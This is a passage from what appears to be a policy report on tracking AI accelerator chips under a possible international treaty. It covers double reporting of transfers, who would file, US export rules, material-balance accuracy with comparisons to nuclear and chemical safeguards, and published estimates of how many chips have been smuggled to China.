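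If chips disappeared between the transit airport and Site 14, the notice would remain open after the expected arrival date. A computer could flag this the next morning, and the transit country's messages would show which leg of the journey to check.

A sham buyer is harder to detect because it confirms the receipt, which closes the notice, and then re-exports the chips without filing a new one. The chips stay on its account, and the only record of the re-export may be in another country's customs data. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently, so smuggling may not explain the whole gap. The figures are national totals, so they cannot identify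 a consignment, but inspectors could use them to decide which country's buyers to visit.

Smugglers can also lie about what is in the boxes. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the sender had declared the servers, which were on their way from one Asian country to another, as electric components. Malaysia has required permits for shipments of US-origin AI chips since 2025, so an officer who opens such a crate can ask for the permit. Similarly, if every legal crate of accelerators had to carry a notice number, a crate of accelerators without one would itself be evidence of a violation, but customs officers would still have to open it to find out what it contained.

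## Who would have to file

In the example of the 1,440 chips, Factory 7 filed the notices and Site 14 filed the receipts. A treaty would not itself require either company to file, because treaties bind only the governments that join them. A government that joined a chip agreement would have to give other governments information that only companies have, so it would need a law requiring those companies to report it.

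### From the company to the treaty body

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the same problem because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into inks and dyes, but a weapons maker can turn it into mustard gas. Each member must therefore set up a national authority to deal with the treaty's secretariat in The Hague and pass laws that bind its companies.

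An American company whose plant makes two tonnes of thiodiglycol in a year is over the one-tonne declaration threshold, so it must file by the end of February with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also writes the US chip export rules. The US government then has until the end of March to send its declaration to The Hague. The plant would not get routine inspections, which start at 10 tonnes. The company breaks American law if it files a false figure, but the United States breaches the treaty if the government sends nothing, even if the company caused the failure.

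Nuclear safeguards work similarly. Each state must keep its own accounting system for nuclear material, and its nuclear authority turns operators' records into reports for the IAEA. In the European Union, operators report to the European Commission, which passes the information to the IAEA. A chip agreement could allow the same arrangement, so a cloud company with sites in eight EU countries would report to one authority.

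Passing domestic law and putting it into effect can take years. The United States joined the chemical convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and companies did not have to file until 2000. Governments could meet the 120-day registration deadline in MIRI's draft only if they passed the law in advance or used existing powers, such as the power to attach conditions to export licenses.

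A national authority may also not want to find a violation that would embarrass its government, so the treaty body would need some way to check the authority's reports, either by inspecting companies' own records or by comparing the reports with another country's.

### What each company knows

No company follows a chip from the wafer to the scrapyard:

| Company | What it knows | When it loses sight of the chip | What it could gain by misreporting |
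|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Wafers processed, chip design | When the wafers leave for packaging | Keeps a forbidden customer |
| Packager | Working and failed chips, memory fitted | When the finished chips leave | Sells good chips recorded as failures |
| Chip designer | Model, serial number, first buyer | After the first sale, apart from repairs and software | Protects sales |
| Server maker | Which chips are in which server | After delivery, apart from servicing | Protects sales |
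| Distributor | Buyer, price, delivery address | After delivery | Earns a smuggler's premium |
| Data-center owner | Racks, power use, repairs, customers | When the chip leaves the building | Hides capacity or forbidden customers |
| Cloud tenant | The job it is running | Usually never sees the chip | Hides a large training run |

The foundry can calculate how many chips might exist from the number of wafers it processed and the number of chips that fit on each. It knows much less about who will use them. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. TSMC's production figures for those chips could have been accurate even if the customer's name was false.

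Packagers can hide chips more easily, because some chips always fail testing and good ones can be reported as failures. Suppose a plant handles 4 million packages a year and 5 percent fail. If it reported a failure rate of 5.5 percent, it could secretly sell 20,000 good chips, or 20 times the strict significant quantity. An inspector would have trouble telling this from a real rise in failures. The plant should have to keep its rejects until someone has counted and destroyed them.

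The chip designer assigns the serial numbers, so it is the obvious company to open each chip's record. There are few large designers, so they are also easy to supervise. But a designer often doesn't know the final address, since server makers and distributors sell most of Nvidia's chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older solution: employees watched a production run, then followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. This was expensive and open to abuse.

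Distributors have the strongest incentive to divert chips. Suppose a distributor can make an extra $10 million by diverting a consignment of 1,440 H100s, with a one-in-five chance of getting caught. A fine would have to exceed $50 million to make the diversion unprofitable on average. US export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, or about $90 million for this consignment. That would be enough, but if the chance of getting caught were one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $100 million. A shell company with no assets wouldn't pay a fine of any size, so authorities would also need to prosecute the people behind it.

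The data-center owner has the chip for most of its working life, so it should do most of the filing. It can also report on its tenants, because it knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long. A tenant knows what its computing job does but rarely knows which chips run it. If tenants had to name their ultimate parent company when they signed the contract, the national authority could add up what each parent rents from different providers.

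### Two reports for every handover

Under double reporting, the sender and the receiver each report the same transfer. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires both governments to notify its secretariat at least 30 days before any of the most dangerous chemicals move between them. In the American nuclear industry, the shipper reports what it sent and the receiver has ten days after delivery to report what arrived.

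For a consignment of chips, a computer would compare the two reports and sort the results:

| Sender reports | Receiver reports | Possible explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,440 chips | 1,440 chips | A correct delivery, or two companies lying together | Occasional random check |
| 1,440 chips | 1,439 chips | Packing error or theft | Both recount and compare rack lists |
| 1,440 chips | Nothing | Late report, lost cargo or diversion | Ask the receiver, then the carrier |
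| Nothing | 1,440 chips | Sender forgot, or sold the chips off the books | Check the sender's stock |

If both companies are in the same country, the national authority can follow up on a mismatch itself. For an international delivery, the treaty body would have to ask both countries' authorities, and the agreement should set a deadline for their answers. Without a deadline, an authority that didn't want to answer could leave the mismatch unresolved for years.

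The amount of follow-up depends heavily on how well the reports match. The example country's 14,000 consignment notices a year would become 28,000 reports, or 14,000 pairs. The IAEA's software matches 95 percent of domestic nuclear transfers, and at that rate officials would have to resolve about 700 pairs by hand. At two hours each, that would be less than a year's work for one person. At the 25 percent rate for foreign transfers, officials would have to resolve 10,500 pairs, which would take about 12 people. A shared notice number, like number 412 in the earlier example, should bring the foreign rate much closer to the domestic one.

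Double reporting works well against a single careless or dishonest company, but not when the two companies cooperate. The second report adds very little when one person secretly controls both companies, as with a sham buyer. The authority could therefore treat a transfer between related companies as if only one of them had reported it, and look for a third record from someone with nothing to gain, such as the freight company or the electricity supplier. It would also have to expect reports to differ even when both companies are honest, as often happens in governments' reports of chemical trade.

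### Reports that US law already requires

Under a rule of 19 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil because of the risk of diversion. The seller does not need a license if it meets certain reporting requirements and the company receiving the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States.

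The duty applies to American exporters and also to companies that re-export the chips from one foreign country to another or transfer them within a country, according to Morrison Foerster. If a Malaysian distributor sold servers to an American cloud company's site in Malaysia, it would have to report the sale, while selling them to a Malaysian cloud company would require a license. The Bureau would learn of the sale either way. A treaty would need a double report, with the distributor filing one half and the cloud company the other.

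The rule also covers overseas data centers that begin renting computing power to Chinese companies long after buying their chips, a change that a register of movements would miss. If such a data center goes above the limit of 12 million TPP, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. The law firm also thinks some of the Bureau's claims about the legality of such earlier arrangements are open to dispute.

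The license requirement depends on what a seller knows about the data center's customers, which would be unsuitable for a treaty. US law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and the rule requires sellers to investigate their customers' ownership, but people will still argue about what a seller should have realized. A notification duty is easier to enforce if the movement triggers it, because an inspector then has to prove only that the chips moved and that nobody filed.

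Foundries and packagers have had their own duties since early 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presumes that an advanced logic chip is meant for AI data centers, and therefore subject to strict controls, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. It could do so if the Bureau trusted the designer, or if the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. The rule also required reports on newer customers, which are more likely to be front companies. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

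This division of work is sensible because a packager can count transistors and see how much memory it is attaching, but can't know whether a start-up in Singapore secretly belongs to Huawei. Putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer also means that unclear cases raise questions before the chips leave the plant.

A third set of duties covers remote users and testing. A January 2026 rule on licenses for certain AI chips (Federal Register, 2026) requires the applicant to list remote users who are in China, Russia or five other countries, or whose ultimate parent company is based there. The buyer must screen its own customers. An outside laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States to confirm that the chips match the application. A treaty could use the same kind of laboratory to certify the model and quantity in a consignment notice.

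All of these reports go only to the US government, which can demand them because the chips depend on American technology. China would have no reason to accept them as evidence of what American companies own. A US national authority could start from these reports, but the treaty would need a version that other members could check.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering a further reporting duty in the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS, the bill would require advanced AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted, tampered with or misused the chips.

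The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would allow the mechanism to be software, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler could learn the date and prepare. She has a point, since the Supermicro defendants allegedly prepared dummy servers for auditors.

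The bill may soon become law as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. An attempt to add three export-control measures to the defense bill was under way by July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and as of 4 December they expected to release the final text within days (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The wording of the reporting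 duty could still change.

Supporters stress that companies would hold the data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says that companies would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It adds that chip operators already track each GPU's temperature and power use, which can reveal more about a customer's work than a rough location does. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* favors the bill on the grounds that exporters could choose the method that suited them. The March text may not give them that choice, since Rehman understands it to leave the decision to the Commerce Department.

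The chip industry has opposed the bill. Rehman suspects that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, got the bill's deadlines lengthened. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little by itself, because a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* raises concerns about a clause that raises the possibility of checking what customers run on their chips, and predicts that Chinese companies will advertise their own products as tracking-free.

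The Singapore objection is valid for tenants, but it isn't a reason to ignore chips that leave Singapore. An agreement could cover tenants and departing chips in separate reports. The worry about workloads is more serious for sales, and the simplest answer is to leave workloads out of the reports. A report that a customer rented 5,000 chips for three months doesn't have to include what the customer did with them.

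Nvidia's private view of the bill may have differed from the industry's public one. The company told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the tracking requirements were technically feasible, according to a November 2026 MIT Technology Review report summarized by Newsroom America. This fits with Nvidia's statement in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that its GPUs can already gather the necessary data. Foster's account weakens the argument that the requirements are impossible, but it doesn't show what they would cost or whether foreign customers would accept them.

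The act has a more basic limitation as a model for a treaty. It requires a report only when something has gone wrong, so months without a report could mean that every chip is in place or that the exporter hasn't checked. Regular notifications avoid this problem because a missing one is a warning.

### One organization responsible for each chip

A chip's record is complete only if every company in the chain files correctly. If a chip changes hands five times and each company files correctly 99 percent of the time, about 95 percent of chips will have a complete record (0.99^5). About 196,000 of the example country's 4 million new chips would then have at least one gap. If companies filed correctly 95 percent of the time, the number would rise to about 900,000.

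*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a Georgetown University research center, proposes to reduce such noncompliance by giving the job to one organization. That organization would know where each chip was meant to be, check that it was there and report any that was not, even if the chip had changed hands several times. The researchers name the Bureau of Industry and Security, the chip designers and trusted third parties as candidates.

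The Bureau has the legal power to demand answers, but foreign buyers may not want a permanent file with an American enforcement agency. Designers already have the serial numbers and stay in contact with users through software updates, but they would have to report their own customers. A third party has less to gain from hiding a problem, but it would need legal authority to make owners answer. CSET recommends that a third party certified by the Bureau run the location-checking equipment, whoever does the reporting, partly to avoid conflicts of interest.

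Owners would still have to report movements if responsibility were centralized. If a cloud company moves 1,440 chips from Ohio to Texas, someone must tell the central organization that Texas is now the intended location. But if the company forgot, the chips would show up in the wrong place, and the organization would know whom to call. If each company in the chain filed separately, the record might stop at the last one that filed.

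CSET designed the proposal for US export controls, but China would not let an American agency keep the list of its chips. In an international agreement, each national authority could be responsible for the chips on its territory. An exporting country would stay responsible until the importing country's authority had confirmed the delivery, much as in nuclear transfers. The owners would still file double reports, and the authority would have to reconcile the reports.

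### Chips made and used in one country

Double reporting is weakest when a chip never crosses a border. When an American company buys accelerators made in Taiwan, there can be a foreign record of the sale. But Huawei designs its chips in China, has many of them made in Chinese factories and sells most of them to Chinese customers. If a chip is made and sold within China, the Chinese government would supervise everyone who files a report on it, so other parties would have no independent report to check those filings against.

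Small omissions would matter, too. If Huawei had failed to report 0.9 percent of the 150,000 Ascend 910Cs it shipped in the third quarter of 2025, it would have hidden about 1,300 chips, or roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents, the strict significant quantity. Foreign suppliers could provide a partial check, since three companies outside China make most of the world's fast memory. If a Chinese packager imported enough memory for 160,000 chips and reported making 150,000, it would have to explain the difference. This check would miss old stockpiles, and it will become less useful as Chinese companies make more of their own memory.

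American negotiators would probably ask for monitors at the gates of Chinese chip plants, as the United States once had at Votkinsk. China could reasonably ask for the same at plants in the United States. If neither side agreed, their reports on domestic chips would deserve less trust than their reports on imports, and the parties should plan more inspections to compensate.

### Taiwan

The most useful production records are in Taiwan, which most governments do not recognize as a state. China would almost certainly object if Taiwan joined an agreement as a state. Taiwan is outside the Chemical Weapons Convention for this reason, and the convention restricts its members' trade in listed chemicals with outsiders. A similar restriction in a chip agreement would cut members off from TSMC.

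Two existing arrangements offer ways to include Taiwan without settling its political status. The IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear facilities for decades, although Taiwan is not a member, under an arrangement that includes the United States, and it describes its relations with the Taiwanese authorities as non-governmental. Taiwan also joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory". Either formula would let an office in Taipei collect TSMC's declarations and pass them to the treaty body.

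Chip designers could instead report what TSMC makes for them. That would avoid the diplomatic difficulty for American customers, but it would lose the independent count that makes the foundry's report valuable. The nuclear arrangement looks like the better model, provided China tolerates it for chips as it has for reactors.

### Military chips and secondhand chips

Armed forces will not want to tell a civilian office where their computers are. Under nuclear safeguards, a state may withdraw material for a permitted military use such as submarine fuel, but it must first make an arrangement with the IAEA and keep it informed of the total amount. A chip agreement could have a similar military account. If a server maker delivered 1,000 chips to the defense ministry, the national authority would move them to that account and report the new total without an address.

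The account would need a limit. If the example country could transfer 1 percent of its fleet to military use without inspection, it could set aside 100,000 chips, enough for the loose significant quantity. Other parties also couldn't tell from a total alone whether the chips were training a forbidden model. Some military work runs in commercial data centers, where the owner could list the chips as usual and withhold only the customer's name.

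Secondhand sales could add a lot of paperwork. The example country retires a million chips a year. If owners resold half of them in single servers of eight chips, they would make 62,500 sales a year. At two reports per sale, that is 125,000 reports, more than four times as many as for all the country's new consignments. Licensed dealers could file monthly lists instead of reporting each sale.

The seller should remain responsible until the buyer has confirmed receipt. Britain has a similar rule for cars, under which a seller who doesn't tell the licensing agency about the sale may keep receiving its letters and fines. A data-center owner who knew it would remain responsible for missing chips would have a good reason to ask for the buyer's registration number. The law would also have to say who files when an owner goes bankrupt, because a lender or liquidator may suddenly control thousands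 of chips and have no experience of reporting them.

### Trade secrets

Some reports reveal more together than separately. Suppose a foundry reports 10,000 wafers with room for 60 chips each, and the packager reports 420,000 working chips. Anyone who sees both reports can calculate that 70 percent of the chips worked, and this yield is among the most closely guarded numbers in the industry. Delivery reports are also sensitive because they show who is buying.

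The chemical convention has an annex on confidential information that limits who can see companies' data and requires the secretariat to protect it. A chip agreement could go further by reducing the data sent abroad. To match two reports, the treaty body needs the notice number, the quantity, the dates and the fingerprints of the sealed serial-number lists, but not the companies' identities. The national authorities could replace names with codes and reveal the names only if a mismatch remained unexplained.

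Replacing company names with codes would also make it harder to spot patterns. An analyst who saw only codes might not notice that five small buyers in three countries had the same director. The authorities could share ownership records for a random sample of companies, or release names after two years, when most orders would no longer be commercially sensitive. Names released after two years would come too late to stop a smuggler from using the chips, so analysts would have to rely mainly on the sample to catch smuggling in time.

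Companies may worry about their own government as well. In the United States, the Bureau, which punishes export violations, would probably also collect the reports, so a company that found 40 chips missing might prefer to keep quiet. The law could protect companies that correct an honest mistake within, say, 30 days of finding it, while keeping full penalties for those that wait for an inspector to find it. The national authority would have to watch for companies that corrected the same mistake every month.

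## How accurate the accounts could be

Companies that file honestly will still make mistakes, so a national authority needs to know how large a gap to expect between its records and the chips themselves. Nuclear inspectors measure this gap with a material balance. They take the stock at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with a physical count at the end:

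unaccounted-for balance = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing count

The IAEA calls the result "material unaccounted for", or MUF. It is positive when something is missing and negative when the count is higher than expected.

### Closing the example country's books

The example country began the year with 10 million accelerators, added 4 million and retired 1 million, so it should have 13 million left. Suppose that a count finds only 12.96 million:

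10,000,000 + 4,000,000 − 1,000,000 − 12,960,000 = 40,000

The missing chips are 0.3 percent of the expected stock, a shortfall many warehouse managers would accept. But by the training-time formula given earlier, 40,000 working H100s in one place could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days, or one of 10^24 in seven hours.

The gap could easily have an innocent explanation. About 77,000 new chips arrive each week, so if sites had a week's deliveries still in boxes and the counters scanned only installed racks, they would miss more than 40,000. Repairs could explain about half of the gap, since some 19,000 chips would be out of the building at any time if each repair took two weeks. Missing paperwork could explain all of it if owners scrapped 1.04 million chips but forgot to report 40,000 of them. The parties should therefore choose a single cutoff date for the count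 and list boxed chips and chips out for repair separately.

A dishonest owner could exploit the same entries. The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for unverified discards, transfers to waste and similar changes that an operator can use to get the balance they want. Owners who had sold 40,000 chips to smugglers could report them as scrapped. The expected stock would then be 12.96 million, and the count would match it. A balance of zero is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for each removal. This is the best argument for certifying the destruction of old chips, as MIRI's draft treaty would.

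Dishonest owners could also report the lower number in the closing count and hope that the gap passes for ordinary error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF". To collect 1,000 chips from the country's 90 large sites, they would have to take about 11 from each, which is about 0.01 percent of the chips at a site with 100,000.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose clerks misrecord 0.1 percent of the 4 million receipts, and each of the 4,000 mistakes adds or removes one chip. If the mistakes are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, most cancel. The typical net error is the square root of 4,000, or about 63 chips, and it stays below about 125 chips in 95 years out of 100. If every mistake goes in the same direction, the net error is 4,000 chips, four times the significant quantity for a strict agreement.

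Random errors vary by chance, while systematic errors keep the same direction. Repeating a measurement reduces only the random error. Most real records would contain both kinds, and even a slight bias affects the total more than chance does. If 60 percent of the 4,000 mistakes overstated receipts and 40 percent understated them, the net error would be about 800 chips.

Chip records would probably tend to overstate the stock. Owners have good reason to record the arrival of chips they have paid for, but gain little by reporting those they throw away.

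Unclear definitions can cause much larger errors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million GPUs of its Blackwell generation. Epoch AI explains that he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so the number of packages was 3 million. A company that used his definition in a register of packages would report twice as many as it held.

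Faulty software can also bias every total in the same direction. Epoch AI (2026) corrected its chip ownership figures after failing to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. The error had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. The correction brought the ownership figures into line with Epoch AI's separate sales figures, so comparing two sets of accounts can reveal errors that rerunning the same calculation would repeat.

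Random errors produce a larger net error when each one affects a whole consignment. The country's new chips would fill about 2,800 consignments of 1,440 chips. If clerks entered 0.1 percent of these twice or not at all, about three entries a year would be wrong, and the typical net error would be 2,400 chips, compared with 63 if the same share of chips were misrecorded one at a time. The typical net error is the square root of the product of the number of misrecorded chips and the batch size. But a missing consignment is much easier to find than a missing chip, because the other company's report would have no match.

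The IAEA also adds up balances over several periods, which helps to reveal slow theft. If a thief took 100 chips a year and the random error was 63, one year's loss would be hard to distinguish from chance. After ten years, the loss would have reached 1,000 chips, while the random errors would typically add up to about 200 (63 × √10). But the thief would have had years to use the chips by then.

### Why percentages mislead

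The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects when different kinds of nuclear plant close a material balance. It set these values in the 1970s from operating experience and considers them achievable under normal conditions. The last column applies the same percentages to 13 million chips.

| Type of plant | Expected uncertainty | Same share of 13 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 26,000 |
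| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 39,000 |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 65,000 |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% | 104,000 |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 130,000 |
| Separate scrap storage | 4% | 520,000 |
| Separate waste storage | 25% | 3,250,000 |

By this standard, the example country has done as well as a uranium fuel plant. But the nuclear figures cover errors in weighing and analyzing material, and the IAEA's error estimates exclude mistakes such as copying a number wrongly. Chips don't need to be weighed, so nearly all the errors in chip accounts would be the kind the nuclear figures exclude. The IAEA investigates any nonzero balance for whole items such as fuel assemblies. The rows for scrap and waste are a more useful warning, because broken and rejected chips would probably also be the worst-documented part of a chip inventory.

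A better test is whether the accounts could reveal the loss of a significant quantity. The IAEA generally accepts a false-alarm probability of around 1 percent and, at its high verification level, aims for a 90 percent chance of detection. If errors follow a bell curve, meeting both targets requires the loss to be at least about 3.6 times the typical error (the standard deviation). To detect 1,000 missing chips, the typical error could be no more than about 280 chips, or 0.002 percent of the stock. To detect 100,000, it could be about 28,000 chips, or 0.2 percent, the accuracy the IAEA expects of an enrichment plant.

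Balancing the accounts separately for each site would make a concentrated loss easier to see. If the typical error at a site with 100,000 chips were 100 chips, the loss of 1,000 there would be obvious. Site-by-site accounts would also produce more false alarms, about 21 a year if the authority tested all 2,090 registered clusters annually at the 1 percent level. A thief could still make a loss harder to detect by spreading it over many sites.

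An accuracy target set as a percentage becomes less useful as a country's stock of chips grows. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the example country's stock grew at that rate and the gap in its accounts stayed at 0.3 percent, the gap would widen from 40,000 H100-equivalents to 100,000 after one year and 250,000 after two. The danger depends on how many chips are missing, not on their share of the total, so an agreement should state its accuracy target in H100-equivalents.

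### What governments report about chemical trade

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good test of double reporting between governments. Each year, its members declare how much of certain chemicals they imported from and exported to each of the other members. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) explains that a discrepancy exists if only one of the two governments declares a trade above a set threshold, or if their figures differ by more than the threshold.

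Of the 807 transfers above the threshold in the declarations for 2023, 567 (70 percent) had discrepancies, according to OPCW (2025), the annual report of the organization that administers the convention. The discrepancies involved 89 countries. The share was slightly higher for 2019, at 71 percent (581 of 817 transfers).

One reason may be that each figure is a national total for the year, which OPCW (2022) calls "aggregate national data". A government has to add up reports from many companies, and a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January can fall into different years for the two countries. When the totals disagree, they don't show which shipment caused the difference. The 70 percent figure is based on the number of mismatched entries, not tonnes, so it doesn't measure how much of the chemicals is unaccounted for.

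Governments did better under the stricter rule for the most dangerous chemicals, which requires advance notice of transfers. Declarations for 2023 included 29 such transfers. The sending and receiving governments both notified and declared 28 of them, and only the receiving government reported the other. With so few transfers, the long-run failure rate could be from below 1 percent to about 18 percent, but it is clearly much lower than the rate for annual totals.

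Notices for chip consignments would be closer to the stricter rule, because each would describe a single delivery. If one in 29 of the example country's 14,000 consignment handovers failed to match, officials would have about 480 cases a year to resolve. At the failure rate for annual totals, they would have about 9,800. Chips are also easier to count than chemicals, which companies may sell in mixtures of different strengths. But the 29 transfers involved substances that governments watch very closely, and a busy chip distributor might be less careful.

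Lists of sites can be wrong too. In 108 of the 200 inspections the OPCW carried out at chemical industry sites in 2024, inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Three of the 200 were at plants that did not qualify for inspection, because of errors in their declarations. A chip register with a similar error rate, about 1.5%, would have a few dozen wrongly described sites among its 2,090. Only 76 of the 102 countries that submitted annual declarations met the deadline.

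These figures mostly describe governments that were trying to comply. Syria amended its first chemical weapons declaration 20 times, with additions including a production plant and four research facilities. 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised were still unresolved at the end of 2024. An error rate measured among honest members would be of little use to chip inspectors dealing with a government that leaves out a whole site.

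### Serial numbers in a war zone

The United States uses serial numbers to monitor some of the military equipment it gives to other countries, including Stinger and Javelin missiles and night-vision devices. It is supposed to check each item after delivery and then once a year. In June 2023, checks were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion of this equipment in Ukraine, or 59 percent, according to a Pentagon inspector general's report that Breaking Defense (2024) described.

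By May 2024 the overdue share had fallen to 12 percent, even though the total value had risen to $2.6 billion. The Defense Department inspector general's second report, *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024), attributes the drop to better American procedures and to Ukrainian forces reporting their own counts. The US military had also begun to supply more serial numbers before shipment.

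The percentages measure how much of the list was overdue for a check, not how many weapons were missing. Task & Purpose points out that the first report did not examine whether anyone had diverted weapons.

Much of the original backlog came from the war. The US embassy in Kyiv closed, and American staff could not start counting even the weapons on their way to Ukraine until July 2022. Data centers are far easier places to work, and chips, unlike missiles, aren't destroyed when they are used, so the 12 percent is probably a pessimistic guide for registered sites. But some of the backlog came from ordinary office failures that could happen anywhere, such as weapons that arrived before their serial numbers and completed counts that nobody entered promptly.

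The findings on weapons that reached Ukraine through another country are more relevant to chips. The database had no inventory data for 30 percent of these weapons, because the Defense and State Departments had not agreed on who should tell the sending and receiving offices about a transfer. Secondhand chips would create the same problem. If owners in the example country resold 500,000 chips a year and 30 percent went missing from the records, the authority would lose track of 150,000 a year, more than the significant quantity for a loose agreement.

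### False alarms in European pharmacies

When the EU's medicines verification system was new, its false-alert rate was about 3 percent. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, the system's operators thought authorities could not rely on the alerts until the rate had fallen at least a hundredfold. Until then, they wanted pharmacists to keep dispensing packs that triggered false alerts, to avoid shortages.

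The rate of all alerts has since fallen to 0.08 percent. Queirós puts the decline between January 2023 and December 2025 at 56 percent, which implies a rate of about 0.18 percent at the start of that period. If the early and recent figures are comparable, the rate has fallen nearly fortyfold overall. With 14 billion transactions a year, the system would still produce about 11 million alerts a year. A 2024 European Commission report found that some national systems still triggered too many false alerts and that many pharmacies were not connected.

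Scanning a chip on arrival is similar to scanning a pack of pills, so the recent alert rate is a reasonable guide to how often a mature chip system would flag a notice, and the early rate is a better guide to its first year. At 3 percent, the example country's 22 million single-chip notices would produce 660,000 alerts, and officials might learn to ignore them, including the few that pointed to a theft.

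Alerts cover only the packs that somebody scans. Queirós also gives a "decommissioning" rate of 90 percent for December 2025. If that is the share of packs that pharmacists marked as used, about one pack in ten left the supply chain without a final entry. Every missing final entry makes the recorded balance too high. If owners failed to report 10 percent of the example country's retirements, the records would include 100,000 chips that no longer existed, and the authority could easily mistake a theft of the same size for more missing paperwork.

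### Estimating chip stocks from outside

Nobody yet runs a national account of AI chips, so the public figures come from analysts. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the company's revenue from AI computing products. It divides the revenue among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each amount by an average price. It estimates, for example, that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from H100s and H200s. That would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000, so a $5,000 difference in the assumed price changes the total by about 800,000 chips.

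According to Epoch AI, most of the resulting 90 percent ranges span about a factor of two, or roughly 1.5 times in either direction from the central estimate. For the example country, an outside estimate of 13 million chips would therefore have a range of about 9 million to nearly 20 million. Epoch AI's estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon. They also don't account for chips being retired, which matters little while sales are growing fast but would matter more if growth slowed.

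Huang's statement in late 2025 allowed a partial check of Epoch AI's model. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and 3 million Blackwells outside China through October. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so it was about 8 percent too high for Hopper and 15 percent too low for Blackwell. The combined total was only 2 percent too low, perhaps because the model had assigned some Blackwell revenue to the older chips. However, Epoch AI took Huang's statement into account when it chose some of its Hopper prices, which weakens the check.

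For one company, outsiders can attempt something like a material balance. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites. If Megaspeed started with no chips and never passed any on, the sum is:

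0 + 136,000 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000

That is 37 percent of the imports, but it doesn't prove smuggling. Some chips may have been in storage or in transit, and Megaspeed may have sold others legally. Outsiders have no record of removals, the third term in the equation. Under a notification system, Megaspeed would have had to report those removals or show inspectors the chips.

### How many chips smugglers have taken

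Epoch AI lists 12 allegations of diversion from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case and the Megaspeed gap make up about 90 percent of that capacity. Only these two exceed the loose significant quantity of 100,000, but nine of the 12 exceed the strict quantity of 1,000. Most of the allegations remain unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

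Epoch AI used two methods to estimate undetected smuggling. One scaled up the known cases by an assumed detection rate and allowed for false or exaggerated allegations, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The other multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each might sell, which gave about 700,000. The combined median was 660,000, or about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

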